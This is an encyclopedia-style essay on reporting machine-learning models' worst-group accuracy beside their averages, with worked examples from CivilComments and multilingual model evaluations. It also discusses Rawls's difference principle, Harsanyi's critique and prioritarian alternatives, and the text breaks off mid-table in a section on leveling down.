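# Worst-group performance reporting and Rawlsian maximin fairness in machine-learning benchmarks

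## What an average score hides

Worst-group performance reporting means publishing a machine-learning model's accuracy on the group of people, or the part of the data, where it does worst. Most published scores are averages over a whole test, and an average can rise while a small group of users gets poor results. Some researchers therefore want developers to publish the lowest group score beside the average, and some would rank models by that lowest score. Supporters often appeal to the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that social and economic inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged.

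### Benchmarks, leaderboards and groups

A benchmark is a fixed task and set of examples on which researchers score and compare models. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes the recipe as splitting the data into a training set and a test set, letting developers do anything they like with the training set, and then ranking their models on the test set. The split matters because a model that has already seen the test items may have memorized the answers.

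A model's accuracy is the share of test items it gets right. On MNIST, an old benchmark of handwritten digits, current methods reach about 99.87%, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). That is about 13 mistakes on 10,000 test images, and researchers regard the task as solved.

A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by their scores on a benchmark. Hardt considers the ranking more important than the scores. On the image benchmarks of the 2010s, models mostly kept the same order from one dataset to another, but their accuracy figures changed. If people take away the order from a benchmark, then the number used to rank the models matters a great deal. On leaderboards for language tasks, that number is usually an average, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) point out in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*.

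A group is a set of test examples that share an attribute. It could be questions in one language, satellite images of one continent, or photographs of people of one sex and skin type, as in the Gender Shades audit of commercial face-analysis software. Evaluators must define the groups before they can identify the one with the worst score.

### Two models, two winners

Suppose two models answer all 1,000 items in a test set, 900 from group A and 100 from group B.

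| | Group A (900 items) | Group B (100 items) | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 95% (855 right) | 60% (60 right) | 91.5% | 60% |
| Model Y | 91% (819 right) | 85% (85 right) | 90.4% | 85% |

The average is the number of right answers divided by 1,000. Model X has 855 + 60 = 915 right answers, or 91.5%, and model Y has 819 + 85 = 904, or 90.4%. Multiplying each group's accuracy by its share of the test set gives the same result: for X, 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5. X has the higher average because of these weights. Y is 25 points better on group B, but B is only a tenth of the test set, so this raises Y's average by 2.5 points relative to X's. Y is 4 points worse on group A, which is nine tenths of the test set, and this lowers its average by 3.6 points. X therefore leads by 1.1 points.

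Worst-group accuracy is a model's lowest accuracy on any of the listed groups. By that measure Y leads X, 85% to 60%. Of X's 85 mistakes, 40 are on the 100 items from group B, so a tenth of the test accounts for nearly half of the errors. This can't be inferred from X's average of 91.5%, because a model with 91.5% accuracy on both groups would have the same average.

X's lead also depends on how many items from each group the test's builders happened to collect. If they had collected 145 items from group B instead of 100, and both models had kept the same accuracy on each group, Y would have had the higher average too.

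If the model's users resemble the test set, with nine from group A for every one from group B, the average is still a reasonable estimate of how often a randomly chosen user gets a right answer. X is the better model by that standard, so anyone who prefers Y has to justify that choice by what users in group B are owed.

### The pattern in published results

The gap between average and worst group can be wider than in the example. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets on which models lose accuracy when the data differ from their training data. One of them, CivilComments, contains about 448,000 comments on online articles, which the model must classify as toxic or non-toxic. The groups are based on eight identities that a comment may mention: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. Each identity has one group for toxic comments and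 another for non-toxic comments, making 16 groups. These overlap because one comment can mention several identities. Researchers still use this definition. For instance, *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) takes worst-group accuracy on CivilComments as the minimum over the same 16 groups.

With standard training, which minimizes the mean error over all examples, the model classified 92.2% of comments correctly overall, but only 56.0% in its worst group. For a yes-or-no question, that is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. The gap may be due to a shortcut found in earlier work, which showed that toxicity classifiers tend to treat the mention of certain identities as a sign of toxicity. This shortcut has little effect on overall accuracy but causes errors on harmless comments that mention those identities.

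On the same data, *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) found a reversal like that of X and Y. Among the training methods it compared, standard training had the highest average accuracy and the lowest worst-group accuracy. The paper's own method, Fish, had the highest worst-group accuracy, and its average accuracy was within a standard deviation of standard training's, a smaller gap than in the invented example.

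Gaps also appear between regions. WILDS includes a set of satellite images in which a model must identify how a building or piece of land is used. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that scores 55.3% on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa, which has far fewer images in the data.

Developers of large general-purpose models rarely publish detailed results by group. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) graded 186 reports that developers had issued with new models, on a scale of 0 (nothing reported), 1 (a vague mention), 2 (concrete results with little on method) and 3 (enough detail to interpret the results). For differences in performance between groups, the average grade never rose above 1 in any quarter from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. Across the social topics in the study, evaluations by outsiders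 scored 2.64 and developers' reports 0.77, partly because the team found the outside evaluations by searching for work on exactly these topics.

### Publishing, adding a column, ranking

People who object to average scores may be asking for any of three things, and an argument for one does not necessarily support the others.

The mildest request is to publish every group's score. In the example, the leaderboard would show 95 and 60 for X and 91 and 85 for Y. It would still rank X first, but a reader from group B could see that Y is the better choice. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a documentation page for software developers, comes close to this. It lists four models' results in 15 languages on Global MMLU, a translated test of general knowledge, each as a percentage of the same model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 keeps 99.8% of its English score in Spanish and 98.5% in Yoruba, while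 Claude Haiku 5.5 keeps 98.1% in Spanish but only 87.0% in Yoruba. A company with customers in Nigeria would find the Yoruba figures useful. However, the page leaves out 27 of the full test's 42 languages.

A worst-group column is more compact. The leaderboard adds one number per model, 60 for X and 85 for Y, and X stays on top. This compactness is useful with 42 languages, and the extra number can separate models that an average cannot. Anthropic's February 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives Global MMLU results for five models. It lists the low-resource languages one by one and adds a row showing each model's worst gap to English. Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro tied on the average at 90.1%, but their worst gaps were 13.2 and 10.7 points, respectively.

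But a single number for the low end still leaves out information. In the same table, Sonnet 4.6 beat its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, on both the average (88.7% to 87.9%) and the lowest score (76.7% to 73.2%). Only the full list shows that the weakest language changed from Yoruba to Igbo, and that the new model scored 1.2 points lower than the old one in Igbo.

A model's ranking can also depend on whether the column reports the lowest score or the largest gap. On a second test in the same system card, covering English and ten Indian languages, Opus 4.6 had a higher lowest score than Sonnet 4.6, 87.2% to 87.0%. But Sonnet had the smaller gap from English, 4.7 points to Opus's 4.9, because Opus scored higher in English. These differences of 0.2 points are not meaningful in themselves, but the choice of measure matters because a model can narrow its gap by getting worse in English, which would not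 raise its lowest score.

A developer that publishes such a table once may not keep doing so in the same place. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, issued in September, reports Global MMLU as a single average for each model, 94.0% for Fable 5.1.

Ranking by worst-group accuracy is the strongest of the three proposals, because it changes which model comes first. Model Y moves to the top with 85%, and X's lead on 900 of the 1,000 items no longer affects the order. WILDS, which has a public leaderboard, scores models this way on some of its datasets, using the worst group for CivilComments and the worst region for satellite images. Whoever sets up such a ranking decides for every reader that 25 points for group B outweigh 4 points for a group nine times its size. Ranking by the average also involves a judgment, that every item counts the same. A person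 can want all the scores published and still reject the worst-group ranking, because publication needs only the premise that users should know how well a model works for people like them.

### The proposal of 2020 and what it depends on

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, two Stanford researchers in language technology, use microeconomics to argue that leaderboards reward things other than what the users of models value. They want leaderboards to require more figures, including model size, training time, energy efficiency and the delay before a model answers. In a single sentence on fairness, they also propose reporting performance on the worst-off group, in Rawls's spirit, which they say "would also incentivize creators to improve worst-case performance".

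Ethayarajh and Jurafsky thought users differ too much for any one ranking to satisfy everybody, so they suggested that users set their own weights and re-rank the models. They did not ask for a ranking by accuracy on the worst-off group. The slides from their conference talk accordingly show that accuracy as one of five properties, alongside size, overall accuracy, efficiency and latency. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) takes up the idea of user-set weights with a leaderboard on which users choose the priorities and see how models compare under them.

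The sentence about incentives is a prediction, and the paper, an opinion piece, offers no test of it. Publishing group scores can do some good even if the prediction fails, since a user from group B can look at the table and pick model Y. For publication to change the models themselves, and for the better, four conditions have to hold:

1. The moral target is right. Raising the lowest score has to be worth some loss elsewhere, at least in cases like X and Y where the two goals conflict. Rawls wrote about the basic institutions of a society, and it takes a further argument to get from there to the accuracy of a model.

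2. Evaluators can measure the lowest score. They need the right groups and enough items from each; in the example, a single item is worth a full point of group B's score and a tenth of a point of the average. The wrong list can miss the problem altogether. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports accuracies from 0.61 to 0.92 across patient subgroups that turned up in a search of the data, some of which may reflect how common the disease was in each. Among the groups in the patients' records, Black patients showed the largest disparity, and accuracy for them was only 0.03 below the average. A low score can also have an innocent cause. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model that does as well as possible for every group will generally have unequal scores,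 because the data differ from group to group.

3. Developers can raise the score. On CivilComments, Koh and colleagues lifted worst-group accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0% with a method that trains on the group with the highest loss. On the satellite images the same method left the worst region no better off, at 30.8% against 32.3% with standard training.

4. Developers respond by raising it honestly. They have to care about the published number, and they have to improve it by serving the group better. Competition over a measurement invites gaming, which means raising a benchmark score without a matching improvement for real users, and a small group makes an easy target. Model X needs just 25 more right answers to draw level with Y on group B. Its developer could find them by training on close copies of the 100 test questions, and the people in group B would be no better served than before.

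## Rawls's argument for the worst-off, and its critics

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls gave the best-known argument for putting the worst-off first, even if everyone else does less well as a result. He was writing about how to organize a society, and he wanted an alternative to utilitarianism, the view that the best arrangement has the most total or average well-being, because that view allows a large enough gain for many people to justify hardship for a few.

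### Choosing principles behind a veil

Rawls imagines people who must agree, once and for all, on the principles that will govern their society. Each wants to do as well as possible and takes no interest in how the others do. They choose behind what Rawls calls a veil of ignorance. They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, wealth, talents or goals in life. Rawls calls this imaginary situation the original position. A man who knew he was rich might propose the principle that taxes for welfare are unjust, but behind the veil he can't tell whether that principle would help or hurt him. Since nobody can tailor a principle to their own case, Rawls holds that whatever these people agree on is fair.

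According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls used the agreement to work out what follows from convictions about fairness that people already hold. The agreement never took place, and he did not think it binds anyone.

Rawls argues that the people behind the veil would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, freedom of speech and the right to vote. The second allows social and economic inequalities only under two conditions. Desirable positions must be open to all under fair equality of opportunity, and the inequalities must be to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged, a requirement called the difference principle.

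Rawls ranks these requirements strictly. Liberty comes before opportunity, opportunity before the difference principle, and the difference principle before efficiency and the sum of advantages. A government may not take away poor people's votes in exchange for higher wages, however large the increase, unless conditions in the country do not yet allow people to exercise such liberties at all. The difference principle therefore selects only among arrangements that already protect everyone's liberties and opportunities.

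### Who the least advantaged are

Rawls compares people's positions by their share of primary goods, which are useful whatever a person's aims: rights and liberties, opportunities and powers, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. He prefers these to happiness as a measure because people who disagree about how to live can still agree on wanting more of them. The difference principle also needs less measurement than utilitarianism. Maximizing the average requires knowing how much each group gains or loses on a common scale, while the difference principle only requires finding the lowest position and judging which arrangement is best for the people in it.

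Rawls applied his principles to what he called the basic structure of society: the constitution, the economy with its rules of property, and the family. He chose these institutions because they shape people's prospects from birth, before they have made any choices. He accepted further inequalities that result from people's voluntary actions, provided the basic structure is just.

Rawls used "the least advantaged" to mean a group, not the single unluckiest person. He suggested defining it as everyone with no more than the average income and wealth of unskilled workers, or as everyone with less than half the median. Under either definition, the group's position is measured by its average, so some members will be below it. Rawls conceded that the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. He added that sex, race and culture can define further social positions to consider if a society attaches unequal basic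 rights to them, though he expected that a just society would seldom need these.

Rawls later narrowed the group again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence* explains that the least advantaged are people who participate fully in economic cooperation and whose physical and mental capacities are within the normal range. Rawls left care for people with serious disabilities to other principles, which he did not fully work out. Critics such as Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum had objected that an index of income and wealth overlooks what disabled people need.

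### The maximin rule

Rawls borrowed the maximin rule from decision theory to explain why people behind the veil would choose as he says. The rule picks the option whose worst possible outcome is best. Rawls illustrates it with a choice among three decisions. Each leads to a gain or loss, in hundreds of dollars, that depends on which of three circumstances holds, and the chooser cannot influence the circumstances.

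| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 | −7 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 | −8 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5 |

The rule leads to decision 3, which yields at least $500. The usual alternative is to weight each gain by its probability and choose the decision with the highest expected gain. If all three circumstances are equally likely, that method also leads to decision 3, with an expected gain of $633 against $433 for each of the others. The two methods lead to different choices when the first circumstance is unlikely. If it has a probability of 10% and the others 45% each, decision 2 has an expected gain of $865 and decision 3 only $680. Choosing decision 3 then means giving up $185 on average to avoid a 10% risk of losing $800.

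Rawls says plainly that maximin is not a good rule for most choices. He thinks it makes sense when three conditions hold together:

1. The chooser has no reliable way to estimate the probabilities.
2. The chooser cares little about gaining more than the minimum that the rule guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls thinks the original position meets all three conditions. People behind the veil of ignorance don't know the probabilities. His two principles guarantee them a life they can accept, so they have little reason to gamble for more. Utilitarianism, by contrast, might permit slavery or serious losses of liberty if the total benefit were large enough. Rawls therefore compares his two principles to those a person would choose for a society in which an enemy will assign him his place.

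### Why the rule alone does not justify the difference principle

The maximin rule is advice for one person choosing under uncertainty, while the difference principle is a standard for dividing goods among people who may know exactly where they stand. They look alike because both concern the lowest position, and many readers took the rule as proof of the principle. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) called them "two very different things" and set out to defend the principle without using the rule.

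Rawls had a good reason to separate the maximin rule from the difference principle. The argument from the rule works best against plain utilitarianism, which guarantees nobody anything. It is weaker against what Rawls called restricted utility, which protects basic liberties and fair opportunities, gives everybody a decent minimum income, and only then maximizes average well-being. People can live with the worst position under restricted utility, so the third condition for using the rule fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Rawls later accepted that the rule can't decide between the difference principle and a rival of this kind. The maximin argument therefore mainly supports his first principle and fair opportunity, and the difference principle needs other support.

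Rawls based his argument chiefly on reciprocity, the idea that cooperation should benefit everyone who takes part. He made the argument with a curve, but it can also be made with invented numbers. Suppose a society has two groups of equal size and can choose among five levels of tax on the higher-earning group, with the proceeds going to the other. The figures are yearly incomes after tax, in thousands of dollars.

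| Tax on high earners | Less advantaged | More advantaged | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full equalization | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| High | 24 | 36 | 30 |
| Medium | 22 | 46 | 34 |
| Low | 15 | 58 | 36.5 |
| Minimal | 11 | 60 | 35.5 |

Under full equalization everybody is poor, because nobody gains by training for a skilled job. Rawls starts from equality and asks whether people should move away from it. Both groups gain from moving to the high tax, so they agree to it. After that, each further cut in the tax makes the more advantaged richer and the less advantaged poorer. Rawls thinks that people committed to reciprocity would stop at the high tax, which is also the policy the difference principle selects.

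Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, objects that this result depends on the order of the comparisons. Both groups also gain if they move directly from full equalization to the low tax, one going from 10 to 15 and the other from 10 to 58. Moving from there to the high tax would help one group at the expense of the other, so by the same reasoning they should stay at the low tax. Rawls gives no reason why people should work through the tax rates in order, starting from the highest.

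The objection seems right. The less advantaged do best under the high tax, but the more advantaged would do better under another policy, and an appeal to mutual benefit doesn't explain why their complaint counts for less. Otsuka still accepts the difference principle, but he defends it with a different account of reciprocity, which considers how much better or worse off particular individuals are than they could have been.

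Rawls also made a psychological argument, which he called the "strains of commitment", that people who end up at the bottom must be able to support the system willingly. He feared that under restricted utility, an underclass living on the guaranteed minimum would lose self-respect and withdraw from politics as it saw others prosper at its expense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds this pattern in the low political participation of the poor in modern welfare states. That is weak evidence for the difference principle, since low participation could have many causes and a higher minimum might fix it.

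### Harsanyi's critique

The economist John Harsanyi began using a thought experiment much like the original position in 1953, before Rawls did, and drew the opposite conclusion from it. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) agrees that people should judge a society without knowing their own place in it, but thinks Rawls gave them the wrong rule for deciding.

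In Harsanyi's version, a person choosing between two societies of *n* people assumes an equal chance, 1/*n*, of being any one of them. A rational person maximizes expected utility, where utility is a measure of how much a person values an outcome. If u₁ is the utility of the first person in the society, u₂ that of the second and so on, the expected utility of living there is

(1/*n*)u₁ + (1/*n*)u₂ + … + (1/*n*)uₙ = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/*n*,

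which is the society's average utility. So the veil leads to utilitarianism. If utility rises in step with income, Harsanyi's chooser picks the low tax in the table above. If an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person, the choice can move toward equality: with utility equal to the logarithm of income, the medium tax has the highest average. Harsanyi accordingly expects the two theories to agree in most everyday cases.

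Harsanyi illustrates the disagreement with the example of a New Yorker who has two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in New York, and the other is an excellent job in Chicago that requires flying there the next day. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes, which are a poor job if the person stays and death in a plane crash if the person goes. It therefore favors the New York job, no matter how unlikely a crash is or how good the Chicago job is. Harsanyi adds that, by the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street.

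Harsanyi's second case is about the difference principle itself. Two patients have pneumonia, and their doctor has enough antibiotic for one. Patient A is otherwise healthy and would recover fully. Patient B has terminal cancer, and the drug would give him a few more months. B is worse off, so the difference principle requires the doctor to give him the drug. Harsanyi thinks utilitarianism and common sense both favor treating A, who would gain far more. He adds the example of a society that could slightly improve one severely disabled person's condition only by denying higher education to many gifted people. The difference principle would require this, however many gifted people were denied it.

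### Rawls's replies and what remains in dispute

The job example does little damage to Rawls because it doesn't meet the first two of his conditions for using maximin. The probability of a plane crash is known and very small, and the New Yorker cares a great deal about having a better job than the guaranteed one. Harsanyi's more serious objection is that wherever maximin leads to sensible choices, maximizing expected utility leads to nearly the same ones, so people don't need maximin.

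Rawls replied to the example of the patients in 1974, saying that the maximin principle does not apply to small-scale situations such as a doctor's treatment of patients. Harsanyi quotes his phrase "a macro not a micro principle" and calls the defense inept. He changes the question to whether a whole country should give its scarce medical resources to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill. That choice affects hundreds of thousands of people, and Harsanyi asks at what number of people morality is supposed to change.

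Harsanyi is right that the number of people involved makes no difference, but Rawls can reply that the difference principle doesn't cover Harsanyi's cases. It governs the shares that people receive from economic cooperation and leaves medical care and disability to other principles. The drawback of this defense is that the difference principle gives no guidance on how to divide medicine, or anything else outside the economic shares of working people.

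Rawls and Harsanyi also disagree about probabilities. Rawls holds that people behind the veil have no basis for assigning any, while Harsanyi replies that choosing always involves them, at least implicitly. If someone must choose between a bet that pays $100 if a certain candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses, their choice shows whether they think the candidate is at least as likely to win as to lose. A person who follows maximin acts as if the worst outcome were nearly certain. In the tax example, someone who maximizes expected income would prefer the high tax to the medium one only if they thought their chance of being in the less advantaged group was greater than five in six, although that group is half of the population.

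Rawls's defenders argue for caution because the choice in the original position is permanent and covers a person's entire life, including whether they may practice their religion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this caution to buying insurance, which is sensible even for people who enjoy risk. It also notes that Rawls later gave the lack of probabilities only a minor role and relied mainly on the other two conditions, so his case depends less on the veil hiding every probability.

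Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces the disagreement to continuity, an assumption of Harsanyi's decision theory. If a person prefers P to Q and Q to R, continuity means that they would accept some small enough chance of R to get P instead of Q. People do this when they cross a road to buy something. Daskal thinks a follower of Rawls should reject continuity and hold that no chance of extra income, however good, is worth any risk to certain things. That may be believable for freedom of conscience, and Daskal allows that it might support part of Rawls's first principle. But he argues that it fails as a defense of the difference principle. The tax example suggests why. If people's liberties are safe under both the high and the medium tax, they are choosing between $24,000 and $22,000 for the poorer group, and people often take risks with sums like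 that.

Others doubt that decision theory can settle the matter. In *The Rawls–Harsanyi Dispute* (2018), Moehler argues that the two men built different moral ideals into their thought experiments, and he therefore declares no winner. Rawls's version represents autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's represents impersonality, the ideal of counting everybody's utility without regard to whose it is. This reading fits what each man lets his choosers know. Harsanyi's chooser knows what everybody in the society wants and is ignorant only of who he will be. Rawls also hides people's desires, because an unjust society may have shaped them. If many people in a segregated society want segregation to continue, Harsanyi's average includes their wishes, whereas Rawls's veil excludes them.

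Moehler's reading explains why neither man persuaded the other, but Harsanyi did show that the veil alone does not lead to the difference principle. Reaching it requires a further moral premise, and Rawls's search for grounds other than the maximin rule suggests that he saw this too. Peres (2021) defends maximin on more practical grounds, arguing that it is simple to compute, which makes it an obvious rule for people to agree on, and that social norms already require extra caution from those who decide on behalf of others.

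### A penny against a billion dollars

Rawls himself raised probably the most common objection to the difference principle, which is that it seems extraordinary for the justice of giving the better-off another billion dollars to depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. The maximin rule has the same problem. Suppose one option yields either 0 or *n* dollars, and another yields either 1/*n* dollars or 1 dollar. The rule selects the second option however large *n* is. When *n* is a million, the chooser gives up any chance of a million dollars to be sure of at least a ten-thousandth of a cent.

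Rawls answers that such cases will not arise, because governments choose among institutions and can't divide money between groups in any way they like. In a society with equal liberties, open careers and competitive markets, he expects higher rewards for skilled people to cover the cost of training and encourage effort, which also helps the worst-off, up to a point. He also expects competition among a growing number of educated people to keep the gaps from becoming extreme.

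This is an empirical claim, and it rules out less than it seems to. Suppose that between the high and medium taxes in the example, the less advantaged receive 24 − (*m* − 36)²/50 thousand dollars, where *m* is the income of the more advantaged group in thousands. This formula matches the table at both ends. Cutting the tax from high to medium costs each less advantaged person $2,000 and gives each of the others $10,000, a ratio of 5 to 1. But a smaller cut that raises *m* from 36 to 37 costs each less advantaged person $20 and gives each of the others $1,000, a ratio of 50 to 1. If *m* rises only to 36.1, the loss is 20 cents and the gain is $100, a ratio of 500 to 1. The ratio grows in this way as the cut shrinks for any curve with a rounded top, because the curve is nearly flat around its highest point.

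So Rawls is right that ordinary institutions are unlikely to offer one person a billion dollars at the price of another's penny. But a lopsided ratio of gains to losses appears whenever a society is at the point the difference principle selects, and the principle always forbids the trade. With ten million people in each group, the smallest of these steps gives the better-off group a billion dollars a year and costs the worst-off group two million. The winners can't compensate the losers, because the curve already includes whatever taxes and transfers can achieve.

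A defender can accept this result and say that the better-off have no claim to gains that make the worst-off even slightly poorer. That position is consistent, but Rawls's reply about real institutions does not make it easier to accept. Harsanyi was willing to use maximin as an approximation, for instance in studies of income tax, because economists can then avoid measuring everybody's utility.

### Extra weight or a guaranteed minimum

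Someone who thinks averages neglect the worst-off need not give them absolute priority. Prioritarianism gives a benefit more weight the worse off its recipient is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a version by the philosopher Lara Buchak, who argued in 2017 that people in the original position would give the lowest position greater weight without maximizing it. Sufficiency is the view that everybody should have enough, and that inequality above that level matters much less or not at all. Rawls's restricted utility is one form of this view, which sets a floor for everyone and seeks the highest average above it.

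These views rank the taxes in the example differently. For simplicity, assume that a dollar of income is always worth the same to the person who gets it, and that the prioritarian multiplies the poorer group's income by a fixed weight before adding the richer group's. With a weight of 2, the high tax scores 2 × 24 + 36 = 84, the medium tax 2 × 22 + 46 = 90 and the low tax 2 × 15 + 58 = 88.

| Principle | Policy it selects |
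|---|---|
| Highest average | Low tax |
| Difference principle | High tax |
| Extra weight for the poorer group: 1.5 | Low tax |
| Extra weight for the poorer group: 2 | Medium tax |
| Extra weight for the poorer group: 6 | High tax |
| Floor of $12,000, then highest average | Low tax |
| Floor of $20,000, then highest average | Medium tax |
| Floor of $23,000, then highest average | High tax |

Both alternatives can therefore give the same result as either the average or the difference principle, depending on the number chosen. A prioritarian would choose the medium tax at any weight between about 1.7 and 5.

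Restricted utility and prioritarianism treat small changes differently. A policy that pays the two groups $20,500 and $48,000 clears a floor of $20,000 and has a slightly higher average than the medium tax ($34,250 against $34,000), so a supporter of that floor would switch to it. Each person in the poorer group would lose $1,500 so that each person in the richer group could gain $2,000, which is what Rawls disliked about restricted utility. A prioritarian who gives the poorer group a weight of 2 would refuse, because the $1,500 loss would count as $3,000, more than the $2,000 gain.

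A floor can also raise the penny problem, requiring large losses for the better-off to secure a small gain for the worse-off. If the floor is $22,010, the medium tax leaves the poorer group $10 short, and society must choose the high tax, which costs each person in the richer group $10,000. Prioritarianism avoids this because it gives gains to the worse-off extra but finite weight, so a large enough loss to the better-off can outweigh them. It can also be applied to Harsanyi's patients, so it doesn't have to exclude such cases. If the drug would give the healthy patient forty more years and the dying patient six months, the dying patient would receive it only if each month of their life counted more than 80 times as much as a month of the healthy patient's.

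Prioritarianism has no principled way to choose how much extra weight to give the worse-off, and people who want a floor will likewise argue about how high to set it. Rawls counted the dispute over the floor in favor of the difference principle, since under restricted utility the better-off would keep trying to lower the minimum. The difference principle avoids the need for such a number only because it lets no gain to the better-off, however large, make up for a loss to the worst-off.

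## Whether the principle applies to a model's accuracy

To get from Rawls's difference principle to a ranking by worst-group accuracy, one has to substitute accuracy for primary goods, a product for the basic structure of society, and a test group for the least advantaged.

Rigobon (2023), in *From Utilitarian to Rawlsian Designs for Algorithmic Fairness*, writes the result as a formula. Let ℓᵢ be the model's loss, or error, on person *i*, and let *n*ⱼ be the number of people in group *j*. The average loss in that group is

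Lⱼ = (1/*n*ⱼ) × (the sum of ℓᵢ over everyone in group *j*),

and the designer chooses the model whose largest Lⱼ is smallest. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this is the model with the highest worst-group accuracy. Rigobon assumes that the loss equals the harm a person suffers. He also assumes that society already secures the basic liberties and fair opportunities that Rawls puts first, though he admits that existing inequalities suggest otherwise.

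### Accuracy in place of primary goods

Accuracy is like primary goods in that people with different aims can all want it. Someone who dictates letters wants the software to get the words right whatever the letters are about, and an evaluator can count the errors without asking how happy the person is. Buijsman (2023) defends a related approach in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*. He argues that no measure of welfare works for every algorithm, so he would instead measure the good that the algorithm distributes, such as loans or health.

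But accuracy is not such a good, and it counts every mistake equally. Suppose 10 of the 100 patients in a group have a disease. A model that classifies all 100 as healthy is 90% accurate but useless to the 10 who are ill. *Rawlsian Fair Adaptation of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) warns that a model can have high and nearly equal accuracy for each race or sex and still do badly on the positive or negative cases within those groups.

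The people in the lowest-scoring group may not be the ones harmed by a model's mistakes. In CivilComments, the groups consist of comments that mention an identity. Flagging a harmless comment about Muslims as toxic first harms whoever wrote it, who may not be Muslim, while missing a toxic comment about Muslims harms the people it insults.

### A product in place of the basic structure

A speech recognizer is not one of the institutions that Rawls wrote about. An essay from the Prindle Institute (2026) starts from this limit to argue that some unfairness may always be built into algorithms. Buijsman replies that companies are part of society and help to shape it. He argues that a society can't live up to Rawls's principles if only its government follows them, so anyone who distributes benefits and harms should care about the worst-off.

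That reply overlooks that Rawls let people pursue their own aims once the basic structure is just. A bakery doesn't act unjustly by selling bread that mostly suits the rich. Rawls's followers disagree about how far his principles reach. Freeman, in the *Virginia Law Review*, describes a debate over whether the difference principle should shape private law, which includes property and contracts. He and several others think it should. But even if they are right, the principle would apply to the rules under which companies sell models, and applying it to each model on sale would require a further argument.

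Applying maximin to one product at a time can also backfire. Suppose groups C and D both use a speech recognizer and a translation app, and each product has two possible versions.

| | Accuracy for group C | Accuracy for group D | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognizer, version 1 | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Speech recognizer, version 2 | 62% | 70% | 62% |
| Translation app, version 1 | 90% | 60% | 60% |
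| Translation app, version 2 | 70% | 62% | 62% |

Maximin selects version 2 of both products, which gives each group an average accuracy of 66% across the two. Version 1 of both would have given each group 75%, so everybody is worse off even though both developers applied the rule correctly. Rawls avoids this result because he judges all the main institutions together. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) likewise argues that applying the principle locally is not enough to make a society fair.

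The danger is smaller when the same group has the lowest accuracy on every product. If group C were last on both products, raising the lowest score on each would also raise C's total. Speakers of languages with little training data may be in roughly this position, which makes the product-by-product rule more reasonable for them than for groups with low accuracy on one product and high accuracy on another.

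### A test group in place of the least advantaged

Rawls also thought in terms of groups, which supports this substitution. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) points out that he illustrated the difference principle with a "representative man" from the worst-off class. A benchmark that reports each group's average accuracy has a similar form.

Rawls identifies the least advantaged by their prospects over a whole life, while a benchmark identifies them by one model's error rate. Suppose a dictation program gets 80% of words right for foreign executives and 84% for unemployed people who grew up speaking the language. Maximin on accuracy gives priority to the executives, though they are not the least advantaged members of society. They may not be the people most hurt by the mistakes either, since an executive may have an assistant to correct the letters,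 whereas an unemployed person may lose a job over a badly transcribed application.

Buijsman also points out that research on algorithmic fairness rarely compares people by income. It grew out of concern about discrimination, so it usually compares them by race or sex. A Rawlsian would want to know how an algorithm affects the poor as a group. In health care, the worst-off could mean either the sickest people or the poorest. Buijsman thinks the poorest fit the principle better, because Rawls was concerned with people's overall position in society, but he adds that treating the sickest first may well be good for the poor too.

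The mismatch gets worse when group membership is unknown and a training method has to identify the worst-off from the model's own errors. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) survey such methods in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* and warn that the "least advantaged" may be mostly misclassified examples. Improving results on these examples may not help any disadvantaged community, and it can make a model overly sensitive to outliers.

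### Equal error rates and leveling down

Many researchers define fairness as parity, which requires a model to have equal rates of error or some other outcome for every group. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, asks whether fairness should mean an equal chance of a benefit for everyone or the least harm to the least advantaged. The two goals can conflict because parity concerns only the gap between groups, which a developer can close by improving results for the worse-off group or by worsening them for the better-off group.

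The developer of model X from the earlier example could achieve parity by replacing 315 of its 855 right answers for group A with wrong ones. This is leveling down, because it makes group A worse off without helping group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
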